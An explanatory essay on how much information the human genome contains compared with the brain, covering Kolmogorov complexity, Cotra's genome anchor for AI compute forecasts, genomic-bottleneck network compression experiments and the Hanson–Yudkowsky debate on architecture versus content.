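In *What is Thought?*, Baum (2004) describes the mind as an evolved program that exploits the compact structure of the world. He relies on the learning-theory version of Occam's razor, in which a short program is unlikely to fit a lot of data by luck. The genome is short compared with everything human ancestors had to cope with, so it has probably captured real regularities. On this view, children learn quickly because their DNA has already ruled out most of the useless possibilities.

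Palermo (2020) quotes a sentence in which Baum goes further and equates meaning with capturing and exploiting this compact structure. Metapsychology's review of *What Is Thought?* objects that WinZip compresses files without understanding them, and asks why a better WinZip would be different. This is a fair objection to the definition of meaning, but it weakens the argument about learning less, because that argument requires only that a short program with a long record of success will probably keep succeeding in similar conditions.

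The inventor Ray Kurzweil drew a bolder conclusion, calling the brain "at least 100 million times simpler than it appears" because its design is in the genome. He made the claim in a blog comment quoted in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*. According to a post by the biologist PZ Myers on Gizmodo, Kurzweil estimated that the genome would compress to about 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that, 25 million bytes, to the brain and equated it with a million lines of code. He was answering people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines.

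### A genome needs a cell

The length of a description depends on what its reader already has. The conditional complexity of x given y is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it receives y as input:

K(x | y) = min { length of p : U(p, y) = x }

Asimov Press' *How Much Information is in DNA?* explains that some algorithms shrink a person's DNA by more than 99% by storing only its differences from a reference genome. This reduces a 775-megabyte genome to less than 8 megabytes. But the recipient must already have the reference, so 8 megabytes is an upper bound on K(genome | reference), not on K(genome).

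The genome works as a description only for a fertilised egg in a suitable environment. The egg contains the machinery that reads DNA, and the laws of chemistry determine how the resulting proteins fold and interact. To produce a brain from the genome's 775 megabytes, an ordinary computer would also need a program that simulates cells, and the length of that program is part of the unconditional complexity.

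The sound part of Myers's criticism is that the genome does not contain the brain's design. The genome contains molecular tools and conditional rules that make cells respond to their surroundings, and the brain develops through cell interactions that biologists mostly do not understand.

Nobody has calculated how much information the egg adds to the genome, but there are reasons to think it adds little that is specific to brains. The egg contains no list of synapses, and cells throughout the body use much of the same machinery. The genome also encodes the proteins in that machinery. The laws of chemistry may have a short description, although simulating them for a whole embryo would take an enormous amount of computation.

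Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, adds that development starts with a seed of information and gains more through later interactions. A deterministic process can add hardly any complexity, as the discussion of closed systems showed, so almost all of the added information must come from the environment or from chance. Identical twins have the same genome but different synapses, so a complete description of either brain must include many accidents of growth. Those accidents can make a brain's K enormous without making its design complicated, just as measurement errors lengthen a record of planetary positions without complicating the law of gravity.

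Kurzweil replied that he had offered an argument from information theory, not a method for reverse-engineering the brain. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) points out that both men agreed nobody could work out the brain's design by examining the genome alone. Kurzweil's limit on complexity is therefore roughly right, if we take the cell as given. But since a million lines of code that nobody can read would not help an engineer much, the limit gives little support to any estimate of how hard the work would be.

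### What people learn after birth

Genome size also limits only how much information people inherit. An adult has learned a language, thousands of faces and perhaps a trade, none of which the genome contains.

Cotra puts the time from infancy to peak productivity at a billion seconds, or about 32 years. If a person retained just over 6 bits from each second, experience would add as much information as the whole genome contains. Nobody knows the true rate, but the example shows that people could easily learn more information than they inherit. Someone who reproduced only the inherited part would have the equivalent of a newborn, which would still need to learn from experience.

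Inheritance may greatly shorten that upbringing. The language model GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which Cotra calculates would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. She suggests that babies may have built-in expectations about faces, language and physical objects that help them learn faster. The genome is large enough to hold many such expectations.

### What it cost to find the genome

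A short description can be extremely hard to find, because the time universal search takes doubles with every extra bit. There are 2^6,200,000,000 possible sequences as long as the human genome, a number with nearly 1.9 billion digits. Natural selection avoided trying most of them by modifying organisms that already worked, but it still took hundreds of millions of years.

Cotra roughly estimates that all animal nervous systems since the first neurons have performed 10^41 operations in total, based on 10^25 operations a second for 10^16 seconds. By her figures, that is 10^17 times the number one human brain performs in its first 32 years, which is about 10^24. Much of the activity in those nervous systems had nothing to do with a search for intelligence, and engineers may have far better methods than mutation and selection. But an estimate of the effort needed to build intelligence has to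 include some computation for search, and the length of the genome does not measure how much.

### The genome anchor

Cotra used the genome in a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, she estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system. She combined several "biological anchors", each using a quantity from biology as a guide.

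Cotra's genome anchor assumes that the AI system would use about as much computation per second as a human brain, or somewhat more, but would have only as many trainable parameters as the genome has bytes, about 750 million. Her neural network anchors assume about 3 × 10^14 parameters, or 400,000 times as many. A system with fewer parameters needs fewer training examples. But the genome anchor treats training as a process like evolution, in which each example may last for years because it can take that long to see whether a change in the genome helped.

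Suppose the system performs 10^16 operations a second, and training requires one four-year trial for each parameter. The total is

10^16 × (1.3 × 10^8 seconds) × (7.5 × 10^8 trials) ≈ 10^33 operations

This happens to match the median in Epoch AI's summary of the report. Cotra gave the anchor a weight of only 10%.

She had good reasons for doubt. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter for each input, while this one would need millions. To build it, researchers would have to learn how the genome produces a brain or invent an equally effective way of expanding a few parameters into a large system. Even then, standard training methods might fail to find good parameter values.

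Cotra also tested the idea on mice. A mouse-sized system would have the same 750 million parameters but need only 10^11 operations a second. She estimated that training it with one hour of experience per parameter would cost about $2.25 million. She argued that if the hypothesis were right, researchers should already have had systems that could learn a complex new game within minutes, but in 2020 they did not. Later successes with much larger networks would not support the hypothesis, because it is about how few parameters are enough.

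### Yudkowsky's objection to biological anchors

In his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky rejects this whole approach to forecasting. He points out that a human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to help, and he expects the same to be true of computation. He thinks the computation needed depends mainly on how much people know about building minds, which cannot be learned from biology.

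Yudkowsky's essay is about biological anchors in general, but its reasoning applies to the genome anchor. A byte of DNA and a parameter of a neural network both store information but do very different jobs. This is an objection to using 750 million as an estimate for AI. It does not affect the limit on what people inherit, which follows from counting possible genomes, taking the cell as given.

Cotra's overall forecast centred on about 2050, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) considers implausibly late. It attributes the error mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected better algorithms to make each unit of computation about 1.3 times as effective every year, but according to later data the figure is about 3. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network that can plan hours or days ahead, would hardly have changed her forecast, so the forecast's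 failure is not a test of the genome anchor.

### Squeezing a network through a small genome

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls the mismatch between the genome and the brain's wiring the "genomic bottleneck". Shuvaev, Zador and their colleagues asked whether a small set of rules could produce a network that works before it has learned anything.

They used two neural networks. The large one performs a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and the small one represents the genome. Every neuron in the large network has a label made of zeros and ones. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and calculates the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces all the connection strengths in the large network.

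To find good rules, the researchers trained the large network briefly on its task and then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections. They used the small network's imperfect reproduction as the starting point for the next round, and repeated this 500 times for the image tasks. The table shows how well the large networks performed with connections taken directly from the small ones.

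| Task | Parameters in large network | Compression | Correct without further training | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Networks with random connections get about 10% right on either task. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections for the digit task, the score fell to that level, so the arrangement of the connections mattered, not just the mix of strong and weak ones. In the video game BeamRider, a network compressed about 3,500-fold played almost as well from the start as a fully trained one.

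The compressed rules sometimes helped with new tasks. Rules learned from photographs helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as copying all the original connections did, but with 92 times fewer parameters. When the researchers transferred only the lowest layers, the compressed rules worked better than copying. With compressed rules, a simulated running animal also adapted faster to stronger gravity, apparently because the rules produced ordinary running, whereas uncompressed training often led to tricks such as sliding on its back.

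Other results were less encouraging. Rules learned from digits did not help with pictures of clothing, and the network learned slightly more slowly than one that started at random. On the photographs, compression gave the network a better start but did not make it learn faster after that. These results count against the idea that a small genome automatically produces a good learner.

The experiments show that useful innate skills can be encoded in far fewer numbers than the network has connections. Their compression falls short of the human genome's, which a press release on SciTechDaily puts at 400,000-fold. The parameter counts also leave out the layout of the large network, the labels and the code that fills in the connections, which are part of the machinery that reads the compressed description, as the egg is for the genome.

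Finding the small networks also took a lot of training. In the digit experiment, each of the 500 rounds trained the large network on 10,000 images, for a total of 5 million image presentations. Ordinary training reached its best score after about 20 passes through the 60,000 images, or 1.2 million presentations. Shuvaev and colleagues also let each generation pass on what it had learned, which biological evolution does not do, and they warn that their method is not a realistic model of development.

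### How much complexity a trained network has

The same bookkeeping applies to AI systems. Anyone with the training code, the data and the random seed, the number that starts the pseudorandom generator, can repeat the training and get the same weights. Therefore

K(weights) ≤ K(training code) + K(data) + K(seed) + a constant

This requires an exactly repeatable run. If the hardware rounds numbers differently between runs, the description must record those differences too.

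Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute and NVIDIA, is a convenient example. According to Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*, the model's developers released the training code, weights and training data. The larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on more than 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The table assumes 2 bytes per parameter, 2 bits per letter and an illustrative 10 megabytes of code.

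| Item | Size |
|---|---|
| Training code | 10 megabytes |
| Random seed | a few bytes |
| Weights | 80 gigabytes |
| Training data | 2.3 terabytes |

The code is tiny, but the data are about 29 times as large as the weights. The inequality therefore gives an upper limit of about 2.3 terabytes, which is weaker than the 80-gigabyte limit from listing the weights directly. Under these limits, the weights could contain thousands of times as much information as the code.

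Given the data, however, the weights are simple. K(weights | data) is at most the length of the code plus the seed, about 10 megabytes. Before training, the weights are simple even without the data, because a short program can generate 40 billion pseudorandom numbers. Any large increase in complexity during training must come from the DNA sequences.

AlphaZero learns without outside data, so its weights stay simple by this measure, no matter how many there are or how well it plays. Neither code length nor the number of weights reliably shows how much a system has learned.

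The human genome is closer to a neural network's training code and untrained network than to its trained weights, because it exists before any learning takes place. Trained weights correspond better to an adult's synapses. Comparing the genome to training code is still loose, because genomes also encode skills that natural selection has already tested, such as a spider's ability to build a web.

### Architecture or content

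In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. They disagreed partly about what intelligence consists of. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into its architecture could account for most of it. Hanson expected most of it to lie in content, a large stock of knowledge and specialised methods that people would have to accumulate gradually.

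The genome's size does not show how much of it describes a general method of learning and how much describes particular skills. The genome argument seems to favour Yudkowsky, since people inherit a compact specification and learn the rest. But a specification the size of 600 books also has room for a great deal of inborn content, of the kind behind a rat's fear of the smell of foxes or a spider's ability to build webs.

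Later AI systems provide better evidence. In his 2021 essay, Yudkowsky recalls arguing with Hanson about how well AI architectures would generalise without extensive adjustment for each field. He had meant his claims as lower limits on their performance, and he admits that his reaction to AlphaGo, AlphaZero, GPT-2 and GPT-3 suggests he had forgotten they were only lower limits. Evo 2 is also evidence that learning methods generalise, because it applies language-modelling methods to DNA. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth than Hanson about how general learning methods are.

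Hanson's view fits other facts better. Language models and Evo 2 needed vast records that people and evolution took a long time to build up, and what they learned takes up far more space than their code. Progress has also been fairly steady. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the computation available for training grew about 3.6-fold a year while algorithms became about 3 times as efficient. It finds that no change so far has been as large as Yudkowsky seemed to predict.

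Current systems have both a compact architecture and a large stock of content, which the debate treated as alternatives. A general learning method extracted the content from data, so developers did not have to write it by hand, as the builders of earlier knowledge-based programs had to. That removes one of the main obstacles Hanson expected, but it makes progress depend on data and computing power, which insight alone cannot provide.
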